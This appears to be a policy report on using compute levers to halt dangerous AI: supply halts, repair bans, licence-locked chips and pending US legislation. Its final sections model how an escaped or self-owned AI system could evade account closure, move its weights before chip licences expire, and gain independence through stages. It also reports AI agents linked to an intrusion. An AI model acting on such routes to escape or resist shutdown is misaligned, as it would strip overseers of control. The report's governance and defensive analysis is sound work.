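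Software progress could also limit what a halt achieves. Barnett warns that a model able to do AI research by itself could improve algorithms quickly just by running, without new training hardware. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* discusses this possibility as a "software only intelligence explosion". If a developer already had such a model when the halt began, the installed accelerators would be enough to run it, and each improvement it found would let them do more.

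## Withholding repairs, spare parts and software support

A halt to chip deliveries would wear down the installed stock faster if it also covered repairs, spare parts and software support. How much faster depends on how often accelerators fail and how much maintenance their owners can do without the manufacturer.

### What keeps a cluster running

A server with eight GPUs also contains ordinary processors, memory chips, network switches, a motherboard and many kinds of cable. Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026), in *HardwareDx*, describe how Google repairs such machines, each of which has more than 100 parts that a technician can replace separately. One faulty part normally puts the whole machine out of service, and the repair then follows these steps:

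1. Monitoring software detects a fault and takes the machine offline.
2. The machine runs stress tests for many hours.
3. Diagnostic software picks out the parts most likely to be faulty.
4. A technician makes the suggested repair. Often this just means unplugging a part and plugging it back in.
5. The machine repeats the tests. If it keeps failing, an expert takes over.

Repairs that do need a new part or outside help depend on several kinds of supplier.

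| What the cluster needs | Who supplies it | Who could manage without them |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement accelerators | Nvidia, AMD or a cloud provider's own chip designers, nearly all through TSMC | Owners with spares or broken servers to strip, until those run out |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Almost nobody, since the memory comes in one package with the processor |
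| Power supplies, fans, pumps and drives | Server builders and many general manufacturers | Most owners, though some parts fit only one model of server |
| Optical links, cables and switches | Nvidia and several network companies | Many owners, if they can find compatible parts |
| Firmware and drivers | Mainly the accelerator's designer | Owners who are content to keep the versions they have |
| Diagnosis and repair engineers | The designer, the server builder or their partners | Large cloud providers and independent repair shops |

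Google evidently doesn't need Nvidia's engineers to find most faults. Its newest diagnostic system covers both Nvidia's GPUs and Google's own TPUs. Compared with hand-written rules, it has cut the time machines spend out of service by 18.3% for GPUs and 16.1% for TPUs. If Nvidia withdrew its support, Google would be affected mainly by the loss of replacement parts.

Other large companies depend more on their suppliers. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported a hardware failure rate of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor.

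### Software support

Accelerators need firmware, which is software stored on the device, and a driver, which lets the rest of the server use the device. If the supplier stops issuing new versions, the old ones normally keep working, unless the firmware requires a new authorisation. The owner loses bug fixes, security patches and support for newer equipment.

Meta found that a serious firmware fault was stopping storage drives in one of its AI clusters from saving new data (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). An owner can't easily fix this kind of problem alone.

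Owners can sometimes avoid a fault instead of fixing it. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied a small control processor that Nvidia added to its GPUs to speed up some driver tasks. When this processor failed, the GPU nearly always stopped working until someone rebooted the server. AWS recommends switching the processor off, which reduces speed somewhat but avoids the crashes.

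*TrainMover* (2024) reports that new training hardware needs frequent updates, including urgent security patches. Withholding updates would therefore have the most effect on a cluster of the latest chips. Someone with an older, stable cluster could skip most updates for a long time, though the risk of an intruder exploiting a known weakness would grow.

### How often accelerators fail

Meta's training run for Llama 3, an open-weight model, used 16,384 H100s and was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times over 54 days. About 78% of the interruptions had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused 72, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*.

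Those two counts give the 9% failure rate used in the previous section:

- 16,384 GPUs running for 54 days is about 2,424 GPU-years.
- 148 + 72 = 220 faults.
- 220 ÷ 2,424 = 0.09, or about nine faults a year for every 100 GPUs.

The next table converts other records to the same yearly rate. Meta reports per-server figures for its 32,000-GPU job, so the table assumes eight GPUs per server. The BLOOM figures come from *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), and the figure for research clusters comes from *TrainMover*.

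| System | What the figure counts | Events a year per 100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, trained on 384 GPUs | GPU failures | 14 to 27 |
| Llama 3, on 16,384 GPUs | GPU and memory faults | 9 |
| Llama 3, on 16,384 GPUs | All unexpected interruptions | 17 |
| A later Meta job, on about 32,000 GPUs | GPU and memory faults | About 3 |
| A later Meta job, on about 32,000 GPUs | All unexpected interruptions | About 10 |
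| Meta, on 100,000 GPUs | All failures | 29 |
| Meta's research clusters, jobs on 1,024 GPUs | All job failures | 108 |

These figures count interruptions, and most interruptions don't destroy a chip. Cui and colleagues studied 855 days of logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. Failed servers returned to service in 0.3 hours on average, so most of the failures must have needed only a reset.

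A few faulty machines also cause a large share of failures. One of Delta's GPUs produced 99% of the most common type of error. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes a server that lost contact with a GPU three times in ten months. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) describes how Meta looked for and isolated such "lemon" servers. The share of large jobs that failed fell from 14% to 4%. That study covered 11 months and more than 150 million GPU-hours, according to *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026).

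Meta's later training job had a lower rate of GPU faults than Llama 3. Salpekar and colleagues credit work on specific faults and the quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs. Memory has since become the most common cause of interruptions.

The Llama 3 record may understate the losses in an ageing cluster. It covers only 54 days, and Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* notes that Meta's chips were in their stable phase, after any early defects had shown up. Nobody has published comparable data for large numbers of H100s after five years of heavy use.

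Industry sources in China told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs a repair. That would mean 20% to 50% of GPUs need one each year. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports a shorter life of one to three years, but the claim comes from one unnamed Google specialist.

A loss of 9% a year is a reasonable working estimate for fairly new chips in a well-run data centre. The true figure could be as low as 3%, or as high as 30% for old, heavily used chips.

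### A cluster of 10,000 accelerators

A company that owns 10,000 accelerators and loses 9% of them a year needs 900 replacements a year, or 75 a month. If its supplier stops selling it parts, a stock of 500 spares would last about 6.7 months.

Until then the cluster works at full strength, so an outsider might see no effect. After that it starts to shrink, and about 9,600 accelerators are still working at the end of the first year.

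If the company has no spares, 91% of the accelerators still work after a year, but the failed ones are scattered among the servers. The chance that all eight accelerators in a server still work is 0.91⁸, or about 47%. Only 588 of the 1,250 servers are intact, and more than 4,000 working accelerators are in servers with at least one dead chip.

If technicians move those accelerators from broken servers into others, they can fill 1,137 servers. Swapping parts nearly doubles what the company has left.

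| Annual loss | How long 500 spares last | Accelerators working after a year without spares | Intact servers without swapping | Full servers with swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20 months | 9,700 | 980 | 1,212 |
| 9% | 6.7 months | 9,100 | 588 | 1,137 |
| 30% | 2 months | 7,000 | 72 | 875 |

The gap widens with time. After five years at 9%, only about 29 servers would be intact without swapping, while swapping would fill 780.

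Operators of Titan, a US supercomputer retired in 2019, moved about 16% of its GPUs between servers during its life, according to *The Economics of Spatial Coordination in Critical Infrastructure Investment* (2025). Operators can also reuse power supplies, fans, drives and cables from a broken server. But this work requires technicians and tools, and an accelerator usually fits only servers designed for it.

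The intact-server figures also overstate the damage. A server with seven good GPUs can often do smaller jobs once its owner disables the eighth, and nearly 70% of the jobs on Delta's GPU servers used only one GPU. An owner can also keep a weak server in use longer by lowering its clock speed or giving it less demanding work, as *When GPUs Fail Quietly* suggests.

Few companies keep a reserve as large as 5%, because they expect repaired machines to come back. Epoch AI calculates that a million-GPU cluster, with 125,000 servers, would have about 20 server failures an hour. If each repair took a day, a reserve of 480 servers would be enough. If no failed server came back, that reserve would be gone in 24 hours. In practice most would return after a reset, but without spare parts the reserve would still run out quickly.

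According to *LLM360 K2* (2025), the smaller team that trained K2, a 65-billion-parameter model, kept proportionally more spares, with four servers for the 60 in use, and had hardware problems almost every week.

### Repairs without Nvidia

Nvidia can't legally repair or replace its restricted chips in China. In other countries, it usually replaces a faulty GPU under a warranty that normally lasts three years.

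Independent shops have taken on some of the repairs. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, describes about a dozen of them. One had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it started repairing AI chips in late 2024, and it soon had enough work to set up a separate company. That company fixes up to 500 AI chips a month, tests them in a room that can hold 256 servers, and charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU. Another shop repairs up to 200 a month and charges about a tenth of the chip's original price.

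At 500 repairs a month, the larger shop could handle 6,000 a year. That would cover about 67,000 accelerators at a 9% annual failure rate, or 12,000 to 30,000 if each chip needs a repair every two to five years. The shops can replace broken parts and diagnose memory faults, but the report doesn't include how many chips they fail to repair or how long their repairs last.

An Nvidia spokesperson called using restricted products without approved support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Nvidia has a commercial reason to say so, and customers of Chinese repair shops evidently disagree. But those shops work in a country where repairing these chips is legal and smugglers bring in more. After a worldwide halt, they would have to get parts from dead accelerators, and a government that wanted the halt to work would presumably try to close them.

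### Why large training runs suffer first

In most large training runs, every accelerator has to finish its share of a step before any can start the next one. If one fails, the whole job stops and restarts from its last saved copy. Salpekar and colleagues report that at Meta's largest scale, 100,000 GPUs, a failure occurs every 18 minutes and restarting takes about ten. That leaves about eight minutes of useful work in every 18, or about 44%.

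These losses occur even when Meta has all the parts and support it needs. Without replacements, the job would also run out of spare servers, and its engineers would have to reorganise it to use fewer. Cui and colleagues estimated by simulation that a month-long job using an entire system would need 5% to 20% more GPUs than it used at any one time. Where a job fell in that range depended mostly on how quickly it recovered from a failure.

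Better software makes training less vulnerable to hardware failures. Meta's engineers divided a cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each training on its own share of the data. When a GPU fails, only its group stops, and the others keep training while it recovers. In a test on about 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent on useful training to 80%. The same method would help a developer keep training, though more slowly, on a cluster that was permanently losing machines.

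A finished model is easier to keep running than a training job, because if one server fails, another can handle its users' requests. Short jobs also rarely run into hardware faults. In one developer's cluster, none of the recorded errors in short tests of models came from a GPU or the links between GPUs, according to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024).

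A repair ban would do little to a small deployment such as the escaped agent on 64 accelerators. The agent has eight servers, each able to run its model alone. If nobody repairs anything and 9% of the accelerators fail each year, nearly four servers should be intact after one year, and the chance that at least one is intact is over 99%. After two years that chance is about 86%. If somebody swaps parts between servers, the agent could have seven full servers at the end of the first year.

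This advantage shrinks when a model is too large for one server. The developer must then spread each copy over many accelerators, and one failure can interrupt everyone using that copy until it recovers.

### Servicing the machines that make chips

Chip factories depend on their suppliers much more than data centres do. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines need constant upkeep by its engineers. ASML counts 314 in use worldwide, according to Jacobs in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*. The company says it can detect when a machine loses its connection and that customers can't move one without its help.

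If ASML withdrew its engineers, TSMC could presumably not keep its most advanced production lines running for long. Refusing to service existing machines would therefore cut chip output much sooner than refusing to ship new ones, which would take years to have much effect. Accelerators that had already left the factory would be unaffected.

The current dispute concerns older machines in China that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* estimates that China has at least 340 of them. SMIC, the country's biggest contract chip maker, uses them to make Huawei's AI processors. Industry insiders put the yield, the share of chips that work, at about 40%, against a normal 80%. Without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over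 ASML export controls* (2026).

ASML may still service most of what it has sold to China, with some restrictions:

- US citizens and green card holders need a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips.
- In 2024, ASML's chief executive said that the company could service its restricted machines in China but couldn't use American content to do so (Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*).
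- The Netherlands requires export licences for certain DUV machines. In September 2024 it took over the licensing of two models from the United States, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece against further controls.

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would go much further. Under the Senate version, repairs, software updates and other technical services for machines at designated Chinese factories would need a licence, which the US would normally refuse. Zhang (2026) explains in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* that the US would first have 150 days, which could be extended by 90, to persuade its allies to adopt similar rules. The House version allows 240 days. In early December 2026, Congress was still deciding whether to add the bill to the annual defence act.

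Supporters see withholding servicing as the strongest control left. China's two main memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+, so a ban on sales alone would come too late to stop that expansion.

The Dutch government objects to the US imposing rules on a Dutch company, and ASML warns that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of its own machines. A service ban might also lead to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company, acquiring the existing machines. The company could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and learn from them. Beijing has also adopted decrees that threaten foreign companies with penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions (IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026)).

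China would have trouble replacing the machines quickly. Its manufacturers planned to build five DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026). At the 2027 rate, building 340 would take 17 years. Production would probably speed up, but learning to maintain ASML's machines still looks like the faster way for China to keep its factories running.

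## Chips that stop working without a renewed licence

Working accelerators can keep running for years after a supplier stops selling and repairing them. Several researchers have proposed building chips that need regular permission to work, so that they can be halted after they are sold. The manufacturer or a government would issue licences, each good for a limited amount of computation. A chip that had used up its licence would stop until its owner got another, so the issuer could halt it by refusing to renew.

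*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a "deadman's switch", which stops a chip unless fresh permission arrives. The reason is that an "off" command, though simpler, wouldn't reach a chip that was in an unknown place, behind shielding or disconnected from the internet.

### How a renewal works

The exchange relies on digital signatures. The licensing authority has a secret private key, which it uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't forge one. In Petrie's design, the manufacturer builds the public key into the chip's circuits, and a renewal goes like this:

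1. Someone turns the chip on. Its usage allowance starts at zero, so it can't do any work yet.
2. The chip generates a random number that it will use only once, called a nonce.
3. The owner passes the nonce to the authority.
4. If the authority approves, it signs the nonce with its private key. The result is the licence.
5. The chip checks that the signature is genuine and that the licence matches its latest nonce. If so, it adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
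6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the chip stops.

Without the nonce, an owner could save one licence and reuse it forever. Petrie's nonces are 128 bits long, and he estimates that the chance of a new nonce matching one from any earlier licence is about 1 in 10^25, even after five years of renewals for a million chips.

The chip never has to go online, because its owner can carry the messages on a storage device. But a nonce is a random number that doesn't reveal which chip produced it, so a licensed company could submit nonces from a smuggler's chips along with its own. The chip would also need to prove its identity, which modern GPUs can do, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The authority could also count the licences each company requests, since a company with 1,000 registered chips has no good reason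 to request 1,200.

### Where to put the lock

Petrie first proposed putting the check in firmware, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024). He thought that in the best case this could be ready within 12 months, and an update could add it to chips already sold. His example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week.

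An update works only if the owner installs it. A law-abiding cloud provider would install it, but a smuggler would presumably keep the old firmware. Firmware also gives an attacker a single mechanism to defeat.

The 2025 design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block checks licences independently and does a simple but necessary job, such as steering data left or right. If a block's allowance runs out, the block stops doing that job and the chip's results become useless. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors in an H100.

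Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors may not be enough. Attackers can learn a chip's secrets by measuring its power use, or upset a check with a sudden change in voltage, and experience with bank cards suggests that defences against these attacks take up space. An alternative is a single "guarantee processor" in a sealed case that permanently disables the chip if somebody opens the case. This is easier to protect but, like firmware, it is a single point of failure.

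Designers also have to choose what happens when a licence expires. RAND has described a design in which the chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. Ansari notes that this resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for paying customers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for either a shutdown or reduced capacity. Slowing a chip does less harm to an innocent customer than shutting it down, but 6,400 chips at 1% have as much raw speed as 64 at full speed. The escaped agent in the earlier example ran on a deployment of 64 chips.

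Petrie's main aim is to stop a secret project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Someone who needed only 64 would have far fewer to unlock, but each would still require thousands of precise edits. Ansari expects that a government with a specialised laboratory could open individual chips, but worries more that a government could secretly add a flaw at the factory, which would affect every chip made there.

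### How long a licence should last

If chips renew at different times, some will have just renewed when renewal is refused, and others will be about to run out. On average, a chip has half its licence period left, and the last one stops after a full period.

Short licences therefore stop chips sooner, but they also turn a network fault into an outage. The last column of the table shows the share of chips that would stop if no chip could reach the authority for six hours and each renewed only when its licence ran out.

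| Licence length | Average time to stop after a refusal | Longest time | Chips stopped by a six-hour fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | All |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 25% |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 1 week | About 4% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | Under 1% |

Owners could avoid most of these outages by renewing early, but a halt would then take longer. If chips renewed a one-week licence halfway through, a fault of up to 3.5 days would not interrupt them. But when the authority refused to renew, each chip would still have between 3.5 and 7 days left, or 5.25 on average. The authority would also have to limit how much allowance a chip could build up, because otherwise an owner who expected a refusal would stockpile it.

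Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. A long licence wouldn't help after a power cut, because the allowance returns to zero when a chip is switched off. If a data centre lost its electricity and its network connection together, its chips would stay unusable after the power returned until new licences arrived.

The 2025 design counts operations rather than hours, so a lightly used chip also takes longer to stop. A chip with enough allowance for one day at full speed would last more than three days at 30% utilisation.

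Refusing to renew a licence is much slower than closing a cloud account. Even with one-hour licences, an agent would have an average of 30 minutes to send its weights to machines whose licences were still valid, and sending the one-terabyte model in the earlier example takes about 13 minutes. Refusing a licence makes most sense for chips that no cooperative provider controls, such as stolen or smuggled ones.

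### How long until most chips have the lock

A lock that manufacturers build into new chips doesn't affect old ones. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute doubles every year, every new chip has the lock, and nobody retires any old chips. After t years the stock is 2^t times its original size, and the original part has no lock, so the covered share is:

covered share = 1 − 1/2^t

That gives half after one year and three quarters after two. The stock may be growing faster than this. Petrie cites an estimate that computing power from Nvidia chips doubles every ten months, and the Epoch data used earlier show growth of 2.6 times a year.

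| Years since all new chips have the lock | Stock doubles every year | Stock doubles every ten months | Stock grows 2.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% | 62% |
| 2 | 75% | 81% | 85% |
| 3 | 88% | 92% | 94% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% | 99% |

These percentages make the remaining gap look smaller than it is. At the failure rate used earlier, most of the old chips would still work after five years. An agent looking for 64 accelerators would care about how many unlocked chips are on offer, not their share of the total.

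Delay also increases the number of chips without the lock. If designing the lock takes two years and the stock of accelerators doubles every year, four times as many will lack it as when the work began. A halt to chip deliveries would stop the share of chips with the lock from rising, so a government that wanted both measures would do better to introduce the lock first.

### What is ready now

Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" methods have a working version. "Near-term" methods need engineering but no basic research. Methods that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" methods have no clear path to one.

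| Method | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud account closure, export controls, physical inspections | Currently deployable |
| Software that checks a chip's location | Near-term |
| Remote checks using security features that chips already have | Near-term |
| Off-switches built into chips | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement by a licensing authority | Requires R&D; speculative politically |
| Training runs that start only if several parties sign | Speculative |

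Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that enough chips would have them after another four years. The four-year rollout is consistent with the calculation above, which gives 94% coverage after four years of annual doubling. Development and rollout would take five and a half to eight years in total, and Ansari warns that by then chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in a few firms that governments can regulate.

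### Stolen keys, lost keys and outages

Anyone who steals the private key can issue unlimited licences, which makes the lock useless. Destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips. Keeping extra copies makes the key harder to destroy but easier to steal.

Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to sign each licence. If any three of five key holders can issue one, a thief has to steal three keys to issue licences, and a saboteur has to destroy three to block them. Requiring all five signatures would make theft harder, but losing one key would stop every chip.

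Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen private key affects only one batch. His design fixes the public key in the chip's circuits, so the manufacturer couldn't replace the key pair after a theft, and that batch would stay unlocked permanently.

A design fault in the security blocks could also stop legitimate customers' chips. Petrie thinks manufacturers can manage this risk as they do for a chip's other components. That may be true of ordinary bugs, but a fault in the security blocks could stop a hospital's computers and a bank's at the same time, which a fault in most other components doesn't do.

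### Trust and abuse

Most advanced accelerators depend on American companies, so the US government would probably have the most influence over licences. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman asks whether the rest of the world could accept that. China is already suspicious of weaker measures such as location checks. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that the country's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about whether these checks could serve as a backdoor, which Nvidia firmly denies.

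Ansari considers the risk of political misuse a more serious objection to remote disablement than the technical ones. A government could threaten to stop another country's chips during a trade dispute, an authoritarian government could cut off its critics, and large AI companies could press for rules that kept licences from universities and smaller rivals. Supporters often compare chip controls with nuclear inspections, but the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of member states and can't switch off their reactors.

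*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would let a national regulator or a treaty body set the limits. Petrie and colleagues have proposed that licences need approval from all, or a majority, of an agreed group of governments. If all five governments in a group must sign, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing, whereas if three signatures are enough, stopping them takes three refusals. The majority rule protects customers better, but it makes an emergency halt harder to arrange.

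Inspection could reduce the distrust. Independent experts could examine the design, then take apart a sample of finished chips to check that they match it. They would also need to check the messages, since the roughly ten kilobytes the chip sends at each renewal could in principle carry stolen data. Petrie accepts that outsiders will trust the system only after this kind of detailed investigation.

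Distrust would also reduce coverage, because customers who disliked the lock could buy from Huawei, which has no reason to build an American lock into its chips. If a tenth of new chips lacked the lock, coverage after two years of doubling would be about 68% instead of 75%, and it could never pass 90%.

### Chip makers and Congress

In late 2026, the US debate is mostly about locating chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require chip makers to track advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspected any had reached a prohibited user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Companies could comply through inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips.

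The signal method measures how long a chip takes to answer a server in a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years. Reuters reported in 2025 that Google already tracks the location of the AI chips in its data centres.

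The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said to him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia didn't confirm this, and Foster says the company put nothing in writing. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points out that prototypes already run on H100s and calls the industry's demand for worldwide testing before any mandate a Catch-22.

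Nvidia has since moved partway towards the bill's requirements. On 30 November it said it would require some overseas GPU clouds to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying where chips are. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is a small share of the GPUs Nvidia has sold. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for clouds that refuse.

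Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers containing its chips into China. He blamed "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that the head of one advocacy group put the chance of Congress passing at least a couple of the pending chip measures as high as 65%.

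The Chip Security Act, if it passes, would let officials find a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify its licence before going online (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026)). If that bill became law by the end of 2027 and chip makers needed only 18 months, the low end of the range Ansari cites, the first chips with built-in locks would arrive in mid-2029. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year, chips with locks would make up half of it a year later.

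## When AI-controlled or self-owned computers escape these levers

Closing an account works because a cloud provider controls the machines, and a supply halt works because only a few companies can make the chips and parts. Each measure fails when the operator of an AI system, whether a person or the AI itself, controls what others were supposed to withhold. The table sets out seven stages of independence, some of which a system can skip. For example, an agent that persuaded someone to buy it a server would not need to rent machines in several countries.

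| Stage | Account closure | Halt to chip shipments | Withholding parts and repairs | What else could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer's own rented cloud | Works in minutes, or hours if several providers host it | Slows growth within months; running machines continue | The provider loses perhaps 9% of its accelerators a year | The developer stops its own model, by choice or under an order |
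| 2. The developer's own data centre | Fails, because there is no account | Slows growth within months; running machines continue | Similar losses, starting later if the owner has spares | An order to the owner; officials at the site; cutting power and network connections |
| 3. One outside account used by an AI | Works in minutes, once someone has identified the account | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | Cancelling the AI's passwords; freezing its money |
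| 4. Accounts at many providers and in many countries | Works only if nearly all of them act together; hours at best, probably days or weeks | Makes replacement machines scarcer over months | Shrinks the rental market over years | Blocking connections; help from foreign governments; freezing its money |
| 5. Machines bought through a company or person | Fails, though a landlord can cut off machines in leased space | Limits expansion; running machines continue | Losses of perhaps 9% a year | Court orders against the buyer; seizing the machines |
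| 6. A site with its own spares and staff or robots | Fails | Limits expansion | Fails until the spares run out, possibly for years | Seizing the site; cutting its power, unless it generates its own |
| 7. Control of chip production | Fails | Fails | Fails, unless the factories' own suppliers refuse to help | Refusing to service chipmaking machines; closing or seizing the factories |

### Developers that own their data centres

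A developer can reach the second stage without any AI misbehaving, by buying computers and a building to put them in. Companies do this for ordinary reasons such as cost and security.

Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI are already largely beyond the reach of these levers, because their parent companies own most or all of the machines they use. According to Epoch AI's figures, Google held about a quarter of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, or about 5 million. If every supplier refused to deal with Google and 9% of its accelerators failed in a year, it would still have about 4.5 million, more than two and a half times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

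SpaceX could close the accounts through which Anthropic and Google rent its computers, but no cloud provider could do the same to SpaceXAI, because SpaceX owns the computers SpaceXAI uses.

Other developers are moving in the same direction, as Anthropic's plan to buy TPUs shows. A developer that owns only part of its compute can already survive the loss of its cloud accounts. Suppose one uses a million accelerators and owns 300,000 of them. If all its providers cut it off at once, it would lose 70% of its computing power, and many of its customers would lose service. But it would still have enough accelerators for three training runs of 100,000 each, or to keep serving many users.

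To stop such a developer, a government would have to order the company itself to act. The June 2026 directive worked this way, going to Anthropic rather than to the cloud providers that hosted its models. A large company has strong reasons to obey because a court can reach its staff, bank accounts and buildings. Its data centres are also too big to hide.

If the company refused, officials could try cutting off its utilities. Cutting the network connection would immediately stop the model from serving the public, but a training run inside the building could continue. Cutting the electricity would eventually stop everything, though large data centres normally have backup generators and might run until the fuel ran out. If these measures weren't enough, officials would have to go in and switch the machines off.

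### Is shutdown simple in a known data centre?

In a short appendix on emergencies in their paper on halting dangerous AI, Barnett and colleagues write that shutting down AI systems is "relatively technically straightforward" if they are contained to data centres. They aren't sure that anyone could shut down a system that has spread across personal computers.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine the familiar argument that people can always switch a computer off. They accept it for a model on known infrastructure, but only if people can notice the danger in time, find the parts that matter, and stop those parts without causing something worse. The incidents of 2026 test all three conditions.

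- **Noticing in time.** Even with records of what its agents were doing, OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to them only four days after Hugging Face had stopped it.
- **Finding the parts.** Epoch AI had identified the actual buildings for only 15% of frontier AI chips.
- **Stopping safely.** Google's mistaken suspension of Railway's account cut off every application that Railway hosted.

The Railway case also supports the claim, because all of the company's machines in that account stopped within minutes. Barnett and colleagues are right about physically shutting machines down, and the word "technically" limits their claim to that. Finding out whose machines to stop and persuading somebody to do it take longer.

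They treat tracking down a rogue AI as a separate task that might be very difficult or effectively impossible. To keep a system from spreading, they suggest measures such as strong identity checks at cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms, and public campaigns asking people not to cooperate with rogue AI systems.

For a system that has already spread to personal computers, one proposal is research into ways to shut down parts of the electrical grid, weapons that use an electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics over a wide area, and pervasive cyber weapons. All of these would hurt far more people than closing a cloud account.

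Sienicki and Sienicki add that an organisation can lose the ability to stop a system while keeping the legal right to do so. If a hospital or a bank relies on an AI system and no longer has staff who can do the work without it, managers will hesitate to turn it off, even if it runs in a data centre they own. Independent fallback systems and practised handovers would make the decision to turn it off easier.

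### Five things an AI system needs to survive

Gruetzemacher lists five "survival dependencies" of an AI system: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. He orders them roughly by how much collateral damage shutting each one down might cause, from least to most. He thinks an advanced system needs all five to operate worldwide, but some of them may be enough for it to survive in one region.

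Account closure affects data centres, and a chip supply halt affects one part of production. Neither affects robots, networks or power. Of these areas, the two levers therefore cover those where a new AI system is weakest, but little of what an established one would use.

Gruetzemacher sorts hostile AI systems by how capable they are and how deeply they have embedded themselves in infrastructure.

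| | Little embedded | Deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable | A "nuisance rogue" that resists shutdown but isn't hard to contain | A swarm of simple agents that copy themselves across clouds and consumer devices |
| Highly capable | A system in its "self-exfiltration window" | A "rogue AI" that prepares for countermeasures and may control money or property |

The self-exfiltration window is the short period after a capable system has begun operating independently but before it has backup infrastructure. Closing an account is most likely to stop the system during this window, because it still relies on computers and networks that people can identify. In the earlier example with fast links and plentiful accelerators, an agent grew from ten servers to 160 in less than an hour. Under those conditions, the window would close before most companies could finish a meeting about the incident.

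He then matches the response to the severity of the incident:

- **Class 0** covers targeted steps that affect one data centre at most, such as isolating a system or monitoring it more closely.
- **Class 1** covers shutting down groups of data centres or cloud regions, denying compute and breaking up networks.
- **Class 2** covers widespread emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure such as power and production, with catastrophic side effects.

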